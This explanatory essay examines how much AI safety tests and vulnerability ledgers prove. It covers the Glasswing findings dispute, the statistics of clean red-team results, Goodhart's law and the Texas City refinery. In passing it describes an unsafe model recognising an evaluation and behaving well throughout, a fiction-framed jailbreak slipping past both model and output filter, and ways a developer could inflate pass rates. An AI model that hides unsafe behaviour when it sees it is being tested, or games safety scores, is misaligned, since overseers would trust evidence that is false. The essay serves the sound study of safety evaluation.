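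Before Anthropic reports a finding, its public ledger entry shows only a date and a hash, a string of characters calculated from the finding's details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company has not changed them. The project's name and the type of flaw stay hidden until the disclosure window closes, usually 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch. This protects the software's users, but outsiders cannot yet check whether most of the listed flaws are real. In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy" about the data and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

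### The dispute over the ledger

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, offers the most detailed criticism. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) contrasts the 37,966 findings with the 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". Garrity reports that the dashboard gained 11,813 findings between his September and November checks, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. He also questions how the true-positive rate could rise from 91.4% to 94.2% while the ledger accumulated 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries.

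Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared these claims with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the individual figures were right but VulnCheck had interpreted some of them in ways the dashboard does not support. He notes that VulnCheck ends its post with an advertisement for its own products. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells Claude as a security tool, and Cornelißen himself runs a small AI-assisted vulnerability search.

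The biggest disagreement is over the number of fixes. VulnCheck uses the 217 entries that the ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws as patched upstream. The dashboard figure includes flaws that maintainers fixed without replying to the report. Anthropic's glossary does not define "fixed", so the reason for the rest of the gap is unclear. Garrity (2026) noticed the same mismatch in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* in September, when the ledger's figure was 202 and the dashboard's was 421. Over the next two months, the ledger's figure rose by 15 and the dashboard's by 208. The claim that fixes had almost stopped therefore depends on which figure a reader uses.

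Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, and it counts findings that repeat issues already known elsewhere as withdrawn. VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates, which Garrity takes as a sign that other people had found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic was waiting to report them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) points out that the two earlier duplicates were labelled "merged", so that count is not directly comparable with the later 1,654. Garrity's underlying worry is still reasonable, because his September check found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

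Duplicates also make Anthropic's own figures less reliable. They make up 23% of the ledger, so the 37,966 candidates may include many repeats. If all 1,654 duplicates were among the findings the firms confirmed, the share of reviewed findings that were both real and distinct would be 68%. The true share is probably higher, since some duplicates may never have been reviewed.

VulnCheck is right to ask why the true-positive rate rose from 91.4% to 94.2%. EconoTimes reports that 5,008 findings had been reviewed and 4,576 confirmed as of August. By November, the number reviewed had grown by 1,368 and the number confirmed by 1,433. New reviews alone cannot produce more confirmations than reviews, so some earlier findings must have changed status or left the totals. The higher rate is therefore not good evidence that Claude had become more accurate.

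Garrity also cites curl, a widely used program for transferring data, as evidence against the rate. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic and published 34. Of those, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck connects these reports to OSS Scanner, a service that sends Claude's findings to maintainers before any person has reviewed them. If the reports did come through OSS Scanner, they do not contradict the 94.2%, which covers only reviewed findings, but they suggest that the rate for unreviewed findings may be much lower. Curl is only one project, though, and people had already searched it very thoroughly, so it may have had fewer real flaws left to find than most projects.

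News coverage introduced another denominator error. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes 4,866 reported but unfixed flaws as almost 13% of the 5,276 entries that were neither duplicates nor withdrawn. They are 92% of those entries, and 13% is their share of all candidates.

### Why the ledger proves neither failure nor success

Anthropic had not replied to Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared, but its earlier posts address the low number of fixes. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws it had reported. Anthropic explained that most of the reports were recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source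 software* (2026) added that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws.

The first reason still partly applied in November. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list (Coopersmith, 2026), recorded 1,596 reported flaws on May 22, less than a third of the November total. Anthropic added more than half of the reports in the November total to the ledger after August 26, but some may be older because it updates the ledger in large batches. Dividing all fixes by all reports mixes flaws that maintainers have had for six months with flaws they received last week. The share of one month's reports that maintainers had fixed 90 days later would be more informative.

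The third reason largely agrees with VulnCheck's point about maintainers. A program that sends people more reports than they can handle burdens them, even if most of the reports are correct. Nobody has published how many hours maintainers spent on false or trivial reports, so that burden can't be weighed against the fixes.

The counts of 217 and 629 also leave out most of what Glasswing's partners did with their own software. Mozilla made 271 fixes in Firefox 150 alone, more than the ledger's 217, and Cloudflare, another partner, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems. So the ledger is not evidence that Glasswing produced few fixes overall.

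The ledger cannot show that Glasswing succeeded either. Most candidates are unchecked, and Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. Some of the flaws would have been found and fixed without Claude, and the ledger has no comparison group for estimating how many.

Cornelißen advises readers to look at the share of findings that maintainers fix rather than the number found. His own project has reported 120 findings in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The fix rate is a better guide to whether the reports were useful, but a company could raise it by reporting only flaws that are easy to repair. The rate is also a poor way to judge the software, because even if maintainers fixed all 5,087 reported flaws, we would not know how many others remained in the 680 projects.

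## How much a clean test result proves

Since people who test AI models usually know how many prompts they tried, they can calculate how much a clean result is worth.

A clean test result is evidence that a vulnerability is absent to the extent that the test would have found it if it were there. Someone who glances into a garage and sees no car has very good evidence that there is no car in it. The same glance is almost no evidence that there are no spiders, because it would probably have missed one. The common reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore true of some searches and false of others.

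Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this precise:

odds that the model is unsafe after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability that an unsafe model would produce it, divided by the probability that an acceptable model would. Suppose a model seems equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. If an unsafe model would pass the test 10% of the time and an acceptable one would always pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.1, and a pass lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 9%. If an unsafe model would pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 49%.

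### Negative trials in medicine

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) addresses doctors who took a trial with no significant difference as proof that two treatments worked equally well. One trial compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although the researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800. If the difference they cared about had been real, the trial would have had a 5% chance of producing a significant result, about the same chance as if the treatments were equally good, under the usual significance threshold. The lack of a significant result was therefore about 95% likely either way, so its likelihood ratio was about 1. The researchers still concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

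The saying is right about that trial but wouldn't have been if the trial had included 1,800 patients. Altman and Bland complained that most trials were too small. Of 71 negative trials from the late 1970s, only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

Small trials can still be useful when combined. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a significant benefit, but the combined results of all 24 showed a 22% fall in deaths. Developers can pool small safety tests in the same way if the tests cover the same model version and the same kind of harm.

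### The rule of three

The simplest way to put a number on a clean result is to ask how high the harm rate could be without making the result surprising. Suppose each prompt has the same probability p of drawing a harmful response, and the prompts are independent. One prompt passes with probability 1 − p, so all n prompts pass with probability (1 − p)^n. We can set this equal to 5% and solve for p:

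(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought this "rule of three" to doctors' attention in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had suffered a major injury to a blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%.

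AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model passes all of them, the upper bound on its harm rate is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174, at 95% confidence. A model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time (0.999^520), but would give about 1,000 harmful responses to a million similar requests.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above 0.57%, a test of this size would come out clean less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance the rate is below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on what the reader had reason to believe before the test.

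Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much prior expectations can affect the conclusion drawn from a clean result. They use Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a new contrast agent, a substance that patients receive before an X-ray. The old agent caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one had caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, which is 12 times the old agent's risk. But a doctor might reasonably have initially expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, with a 95% chance that its risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a serious reaction, that doctor should be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%.

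A reader who claims to have no prior opinion still faces this problem. Winkler and colleagues compared several standard ways of representing ignorance and found that they can give very different answers when there are zero events. For the contrast agent, a uniform prior gives nearly the same 1.8%, but other priors give bounds arbitrarily close to zero.

The upper bound is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening program that had correctly cleared about 13,000 others. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. The statisticians calculated a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder when they used that bound, and 5.3% when they used their best estimate of the false-positive rate, so the cautious figure made the danger look smaller. Similarly, if an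 automated monitor had never raised a false alarm in 13,000 harmless conversations, someone who assumed the highest plausible false-alarm rate could take its first alarm less seriously than they should.

### How far a clean result should move the odds

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses likelihood ratios to work out which claims a clean safety test can support. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, in the security-testing industry. The paper concludes that one skilled red-teaming campaign can be worth thousands of benchmark prompts, a conclusion that suits companies selling such campaigns. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so readers can check it themselves.

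Kaur compares an unsafe model that has harm rate p with an acceptable model that has a lower rate, rp. Most of the examples set r to 0.5, because a 50% reduction is the improvement that Kaur says safety reports most often claim. The likelihood ratio of a clean result on n independent prompts is then

[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]^n

A perfect score on a 520-prompt test is quite strong evidence about a common harm but very weak evidence about a rare one. If an unsafe model fails 1 in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model fails 1 in 2,000, the unsafe model is 0.77 times as likely as the acceptable one to get a perfect score. A reader who began at 50% should still think there is a 44% chance that the model is unsafe. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.073, and the reader's estimate should fall to about 7%.

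We can also turn the formula around to find how many prompts a test needs. If τ is the likelihood ratio we want a clean result to have, then

n ≈ −ln τ ÷ [p(1 − r)]

τ should depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one should allow the release only if the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. If the odds were even before the test, the clean result must have a likelihood ratio of at most 0.01. If the regulator already had good reason to put the odds at 1 to 10, a ratio of 0.1 would be enough.

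Kaur gives these sample sizes for a test with no observed harms:

| What a clean result would achieve | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Leave a model at this rate less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
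| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to support the first three claims at a rate of 1 in 100, but none of them at 1 in 1,000. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items, which is enough only to halve the odds at 1 in 1,000. Testing for a harm ten times rarer requires about ten times as many prompts.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more data. If two models have harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, Kaur calculates that testing each on 520 prompts has only a 22.6% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. An 80% chance would take about 3,679 prompts per model. If a dashboard reports no significant difference after a few hundred prompts per model, treating that as evidence that the models are equally safe repeats the mistake that Altman and Bland described.

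### Harms too rare for a benchmark

Because the required sample grows as the harm becomes rarer, any limit on the number of prompts implies a lowest rate that a clean result can usefully test. Kaur assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. Rearranging the sample-size formula gives

lowest testable rate ≈ −ln τ ÷ [100,000 × (1 − r)]

The boundary is about 1 in 72,000 for a result that only halves the odds, and about 1 in 11,000 for one that divides them by 100. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and use other kinds of evidence. Kaur does not claim that help with biological or chemical weapons is below the boundary, only that existing evidence does not rule this out, since nobody has good measurements of how often models give such help.

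A stricter grader could move a harm above the boundary. If the grader counts partial instructions for making a weapon as well as complete ones, failures become more common, and a smaller test can give strong evidence about them. But to draw a conclusion about complete instructions, the developer would also have to know how often a model that gives partial instructions gives complete ones.

### One failure against a clean sheet

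Kaur also asks whether a clean sheet or a single failure would be stronger evidence. For 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1 in 1,000, a clean sheet divides the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.30. One harmful response multiplies them by 1.54, so the failure is stronger evidence. The two are equally strong when the unsafe rate is about

ln(1/r) ÷ [2n(1 − r)]

Suppose an unsafe model fails twice as often as a safe one. A clean result then lowers the odds that a model is unsafe by the same factor that exactly one failure raises them when the unsafe model's failure rate is 1 in 750 for a test of 520 prompts, or about 1 in 144,000 for a test of 100,000. At higher failure rates, a clean result shifts the odds more than one failure does. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, a clean result divides the odds by about 14, while one failure divides them by about 7.

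Kaur's calculation does not show that a clean result can cancel out a reproduced failure. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1 in 100, even a single failure is evidence that the model is acceptable, because we would expect about five harmful responses from an unsafe model and between two and three from an acceptable one. A single failure in 520 prompts is evidence against the model but weaker evidence than a clean result only when the unsafe rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. The calculation is correct, but the paper's summary that a clean result outweighs "a single reproduced failure" makes the finding sound more surprising than it is.

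A failure is much stronger evidence against the claim that a model cannot do something at all. If testers wrongly report a reproduced failure only 5% of the time, one such report multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behavior by about 20. A clean result barely changes those odds, since even a capable model may rarely show the behavior. Kaur rightly warns against comparing the 20 with the 1.30 above, because the 20 concerns whether a model can ever do something, while the 1.30 concerns how often it does.

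### When prompts are too much alike

These calculations assume independent prompts, but benchmark writers often write many variants of a few templates. If a model refuses one request for a fake prescription, it will probably refuse nine rewordings of it too, so the nine add less information than nine unrelated requests would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. With ten prompts per cluster and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. Dividing 520 by 1.9 gives an effective sample of about 274, which roughly doubles the rule-of-three bound, from 0.57% to 1.1%. With 25 prompts per cluster and the same correlation, the effective sample is about 153. If the correlation were 1, each cluster would count as a single prompt.

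Kaur considers this correction approximate because it adjusts the variance of an estimate, not the exact probability of a clean result. A beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between clusters, is more accurate. Under either method, clustering makes an unsafe model more likely to pass, because its failures are concentrated in a few clusters that the test may not include.

Sampling several responses to the same prompt causes similar confusion. Kaur found an example in the document that Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model in 2023. The company tested 328 prompts and reported that the model had given a response worse than a standard refusal in four cases, a rate of 1.2% per prompt (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If one bad response was enough for a prompt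 to count, the number could be from 4 to 20, or between 0.24% and 1.2% of responses. The per-response rate matters more to users because they receive individual responses.

### Why a test needs a known bad model

Kaur's formula also works for red teaming by people or programs that adapt their attacks as they go, but each trial is then a whole campaign rather than a single prompt. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. To run a second, someone has to start over without using what the expert learned.

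Let q₁ be the probability that a campaign gets harmful output from an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it gets harmful output from an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of n clean campaigns is [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]^n. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, a single clean campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to reduce the odds by the same factor when the unsafe rate is 1 in 1,000.

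If a red team is equally likely to break an unacceptable model and an acceptable one (q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9), the likelihood ratio is 1 and a clean campaign gives no evidence. The team breaks nearly every model, so its rare failures are just luck. Even five clean campaigns with q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.85 are weaker evidence than one with q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a red team's clean results strong evidence. The attacks also have to succeed much less often on acceptable models.

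The usual way to estimate q₁ is with a positive control, a model the testers know to be unsafe in the relevant way. They run the same campaign on it and see how often they catch the problem. If they never do, their clean result on the new model is worthless, however many prompts they used. They also need to run the campaign on models they have good reason to consider acceptable, to estimate q₀. Kaur wants developers to report both rates, and says that almost none report how often their tests catch a known bad model.

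A few control runs leave a lot of uncertainty about q₁. If a campaign catches the bad model in 9 of 10 runs, the best estimate of q₁ is 0.9, but the 95% interval extends down to about 0.56. With q₀ at 0.1, one clean campaign would divide the odds that the model is bad by nine if q₁ were 0.9, but only by about two if it were 0.56.

A positive control can also be misleading if the new model is better than the control at recognizing a test. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an unsafe model would realize it was being evaluated and behave well throughout. The likelihood ratio of a clean result then can't fall below 0.3, even after a million prompts, because the model's behavior on all of them depends on whether it recognized the test. A reader who started with a 50% probability that the model was unsafe could not reasonably go below about 23%. A test that the model couldn't recognize might justify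 a lower figure.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Kaur compares a harm rate with half that rate, which makes clean results look like weaker evidence than they would in many other comparisons. If the unsafe model produced the harm at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable model never did, the likelihood ratio for 520 clean prompts would be 0.59 instead of 0.77. The reader who began with a 50% probability that the model was unsafe would go down to 37% instead of 44%.

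Some of Kaur's results depend on this choice. If the acceptable model's rate is zero, it takes about half as many prompts to halve the odds, or to divide them by 10 or 100. Halving the odds at a rate of 1 in 100,000 would then take 69,315 prompts, which is within the 100,000 limit, whereas Kaur's table lists the same claim as infeasible. The sample sizes can't fall much further, because zero is the lowest rate an acceptable model can have. A benchmark of 520 prompts is still far too small for a harm that occurs once in 100,000 responses.

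Comparing a model with one that has half its rate of harmful outputs makes sense when a developer claims to have halved the harm. Someone who wants to know if a model is dangerous enough to keep off the market will usually care about a larger difference. For example, if 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that the model's rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000 fall by a factor of about 177. A rate of exactly zero is probably an unrealistic comparison, because language models choose their words partly at random. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) note in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that the probability of a harmful output may be extremely small but is rarely exactly zero.

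The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption about budgets, and larger studies have already exceeded it. OpenAI, for example, has used 1.3 million conversations in its work on predicting behavior after release. A clean result on that many independent trials could halve the odds at a rate of about 1 in 940,000, compared with Kaur's 1 in 72,000. The relationship between the number of trials and the lowest testable rate is sound, but that rate falls as testing becomes cheaper.

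*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model produces rare harmful responses. Researchers sample from a copy of the model that they have steered toward harmful behavior, then correct for the steering. Suppose the original model has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular harmful response and the copy has a 1-in-100 chance. Researchers count each appearance as one ten-thousandth of a harmful response, because the copy is 10,000 times more likely to produce it. A few thousand samples can then give a fair estimate of a rate that would take millions of ordinary samples to measure. The estimate may be too low if the copy rarely produces some kind of harm that the original model can produce.

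A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so its possible responses to a prompt form a tree, and researchers can calculate the probability of each branch. Nazeri and colleagues use a program that searches this tree for harmful responses and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search misses most of the tree. The method can therefore prove that a model exceeds some limit on the probability of harm, even when ordinary sampling has found nothing. It can't prove that a model is safe, because a low total may only mean that the search missed harmful responses.

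Both methods estimate the risk for one prompt at a time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated risk beyond the prompts they tested. They measured how likely each prompt was to produce a given behavior and how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of prompts. The growth was regular enough to forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Kaur's impossibility result covers only tests that count harms in independent trials, so it does not rule out these methods. Kaur acknowledges this and calls the performance of adaptive methods on rare harms the paper's most important open question.

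The rule of three applies only to prompts like those in the test, so a larger sample can't make up for testing prompts unlike the ones users send. Kaur found that two popular benchmarks differ measurably from ordinary user messages.

### The older limit on testing software

Engineers met the same problem decades ago with software that must almost never fail. Some aircraft systems were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could know that a program had met this requirement.

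Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a program has run for t hours without failing, and the observer began with a form of complete ignorance about its failure rate, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion more hours must first watch it run for a billion hours, which would take one copy about 114,000 years. They admit that complete ignorance is unrealistic, so they also considered observers who start with an opinion. An observer who concludes, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours must have almost believed that at the start. In one of their examples, the observer already put the chance at 46% before the program had run.

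A clean benchmark result is also weak evidence about a very rare harm. If the unsafe rate is 1 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, 520 clean prompts have a likelihood ratio of 0.997, so they should barely change a reader's mind. A reader who is confident after such a test that the model has the lower rate must have been about as confident before it. That confidence may be justified, but only by other evidence, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

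A clean test result proves less once the program changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be running the program for a long time again. Developers often retrain language models, so a clean result on last month's version is only indirect evidence about this month's.

One way around the limit is to depend less on a single program. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, which meant they needed separate safety mechanisms as well. An AI developer can similarly put a filter on a model's output. If the model fails once in 1,000 requests and the filter misses one harmful response in 100, the combined failure rate is 1 in 100,000 only if the two fail independently. In experiments, programs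 written by separate teams tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder than others. A jailbreak that disguises a harmful answer as fiction could get past both the model and the filter.

Other writers later credited Littlewood and Strigini with proposing a fixed limit on what testing can show, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had never proposed one and that a single limit for every system would be absurd. By then, faster computers had made much longer tests possible. As tests grew longer, they wrote, other doubts became more important, such as whether the testing equipment worked and whether the program judging the results could be trusted.

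Safety tests of language models have the same weakness, because automated graders score most responses. If a grader misses one harmful response in five at random, the rule-of-three bound rises by only a quarter, from 3/n to 3.75/n. If it always misses one kind of harm, such as dangerous advice in a language it handles badly, a clean result provides no evidence about that harm, however large the sample.

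## How incentives shape the numbers that get reported

A developer that publishes a clean result usually chose the test, built or hired the grader and decided which results to release. It also gains from a good result, which may win customers or reassure regulators. These are reasons to ask how the developer produced its numbers, but they are not evidence that it misled anyone. People can also mislead themselves, as managers at the oil company BP did before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery.

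### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical relationship tends to collapse once people use it for control. The amount of money in an economy had seemed a good guide to spending, but it became a worse one when governments set targets for it, because banks and borrowers changed their behavior. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

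The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics around the same time. He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the work it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was President Nixon's campaign against crime. Police under pressure to lower the crime rate left some offenses unrecorded and moved others into less serious categories.

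Campbell's law is mainly about pressure on the people who produce the numbers, but Goodhart's law can hold even if everyone is honest. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the best score on a safety test. Part of that version's lead is probably luck, so it will tend to score somewhat lower on new prompts.

### Four ways to improve a number without improving safety

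Suppose a model fails 50 of 1,000 test prompts, a pass rate of 95%, and its developer would like to publish 99%. Without changing the model, the developer could make the test easier by replacing 40 of the prompts the model fails with 40 that it passes, or could narrow the definition of a failure. If 40 of the 50 harmful answers gave only partial instructions, counting only complete instructions as failures would also raise the pass rate to 99%.

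Training the model on 40 of the prompts it failed might change its behavior only on those prompts. If so, the developer would lower its count of known vulnerabilities without fixing the underlying weakness.

When a count of failures relies on reports from users or staff, a company can lower it by discouraging reports. If the company replaces a simple report button with a 50-field form, monthly reports might fall from 50 to 10 while the model behaves as before. Managers can also lower the count by blaming people who report problems.

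All four can be done for good reasons. A developer may drop prompts because they were badly written, narrow a definition because the old grader flagged harmless answers, or ask for more detail because most reports were too vague to use. Fixing a known failure is usually good. A reader who sees only that the score rose from 95% to 99% can't tell which of these happened unless the developer also publishes the new model's score on the old test under the old definition.

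Companies don't always follow the incentive either, as OpenAI's move to harder disallowed-content tests shows.

### The Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting part of BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The control system showed 7.9 feet of liquid when the tower held 158 feet. Liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapor cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

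The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the causes of the explosion. It also urged BP to commission a wider review, which became the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007). The panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, examined safety at all five of BP's US refineries and did not try to establish what caused the explosion.

BP's main safety number was its recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. Most of these come from accidents that hurt one person, such as slips and falls. Preventing leaks, fires and explosions is a separate discipline called process safety, which depends on things like pipe inspections, working alarms and operator training. Getting people to hold the handrail can lower the injury rate, but it won't stop a corroded pipe from leaking. Workers at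 Texas City told consultants that managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a catastrophe.

The injury rate also did not reflect how serious an injury was. The official US version leaves out deaths, and BP's version counted a death as one injury. Fifteen deaths in a workforce of 2,000 would add 0.75 to BP's rate, the same amount as 15 broken fingers.

In July 2004 the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". That rate was the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan for 2003 and 2004, in which safety counted for 10% and cost for 50%. Meanwhile, incidents in which the refinery lost containment of a hazardous material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of process-safety tasks that staff completed fell from 95% to 79%. The refinery's process-safety manager said that this share had dropped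 since BP removed it from the bonus formula in 2003. Goodhart and Campbell would lead us to expect this drop, although budget pressure may also explain some of it.

BP had incomplete information about near misses too. The vent system that failed in 2005 had released flammable material eight times before. Three of those releases were in no BP database, and BP had investigated only two as safety incidents. A refinery business plan dated eight days before the explosion warned that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" and that someone would probably be killed there within 12 to 18 months.

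The injury rate affected decisions. According to CSB, a BP vice president said that executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, concentrated on sites with high injury rates and so gave less attention to the risk of rare disasters.

The Baker panel concluded that BP's reliance on injury rates, together with a poor understanding of process safety, had created "a false sense of confidence". It accepted that personal safety had improved and noted that other companies relied on the same measure. It did not find enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects. The case is therefore good evidence that managers can trust an accurate number too much, but not that they falsified one. Better measurement alone might not have prevented the explosion,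 since the CSB also blamed years of cost-cutting.

An AI developer could make the same mistake with a 99% pass rate on harmful requests. The figure may be correct but still be very weak evidence about whether the model will delete files while working as an agent on a company's servers.

### Incident reports in hospitals and airlines

A low number of incident reports can mean that little goes wrong or that people don't report what does. Suppose one hospital has 10 safety incidents per 100 admissions and its staff report 60% of them, while another has 20 and its staff report 30%. Both record 6 reports per 100 admissions, although the second has twice as many incidents.

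*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) compared the 2011 reporting rates of English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, with other measures of quality. Regulators used reporting rates to help judge hospitals. The median trust had 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. There was almost no correlation (−0.01) between a trust's reporting rate and its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were. Hutchinson and colleagues had found no link in earlier data from the same system, when far fewer staff were reporting.

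Reports and safety may still be related. If the comparison included all 148 trusts in the database, the 95% interval around the correlation of −0.01 would run from about −0.17 to 0.15, so a weak relationship in either direction is possible. The death rate also covers deaths from every cause, most of them unrelated to safety incidents.

A survey of hospital staff suggests that the reporting rate partly reflects how employers respond to incidents and reports. Trusts had higher rates where staff said that their employer encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and lower rates where staff said that it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). Whether staff had recently seen an incident had no significant correlation with the rate (0.09). Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 7% of the variation in trusts' rankings. Still, Howell and colleagues had good reason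 to recommend against using reporting rates to assess hospital safety.

Reporting rules can also change the count. In June 2010 England made it mandatory to report deaths from patient safety incidents, while reports of less serious harm remained voluntary. *Patient-Safety-Related Hospital Deaths in England* compares the quarter in which the rule began with the same quarter two years later. Reported deaths rose by 30%, from 698 to 912, but this does not show that hospitals became 30% more deadly. All incident reports rose by 17%, and the larger rise in reported deaths suggests that the rule had some effect on reporting, although there was no comparison group.

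At the other extreme, English general practices reported 8,383 incidents in a year, or about one per practice, according to *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?*. Staff in a London interview study said they had too little time to report incidents and saw few benefits in doing so, so the true number was probably higher.

People also disagree about which rate to use for airlines. Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, notes that newspapers, Boeing and US accident investigators have all used different measures. The choice can change how airlines compare. If two airlines each have one fatal accident per million departures, but one's flights last an hour and the other's last ten, the long-haul airline will look ten times safer per flight hour.

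Barnett and Wang (2000), in *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety*, instead estimated a passenger's risk of dying. Someone who took one random US domestic jet flight every day would go about 19,000 years on average before dying in an accident, a risk of about 1 in 7 million per flight. The advantage of this measure over incident counts is that an airline cannot easily avoid recording a death. But deaths are so rare that an airline with none in a decade may just have been lucky.

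Incident counts have been a poor guide to which US airlines will have accidents, but they do carry some information. Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality*, a study of 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, found that less profitable airlines had higher rates of both accidents and incidents, especially among smaller carriers. Financial pressure may therefore make an airline less safe while also giving it a reason to look safer. More incident reports do not reliably indicate better or worse safety, so readers need to know how complete the reporting is before comparing two organizations.

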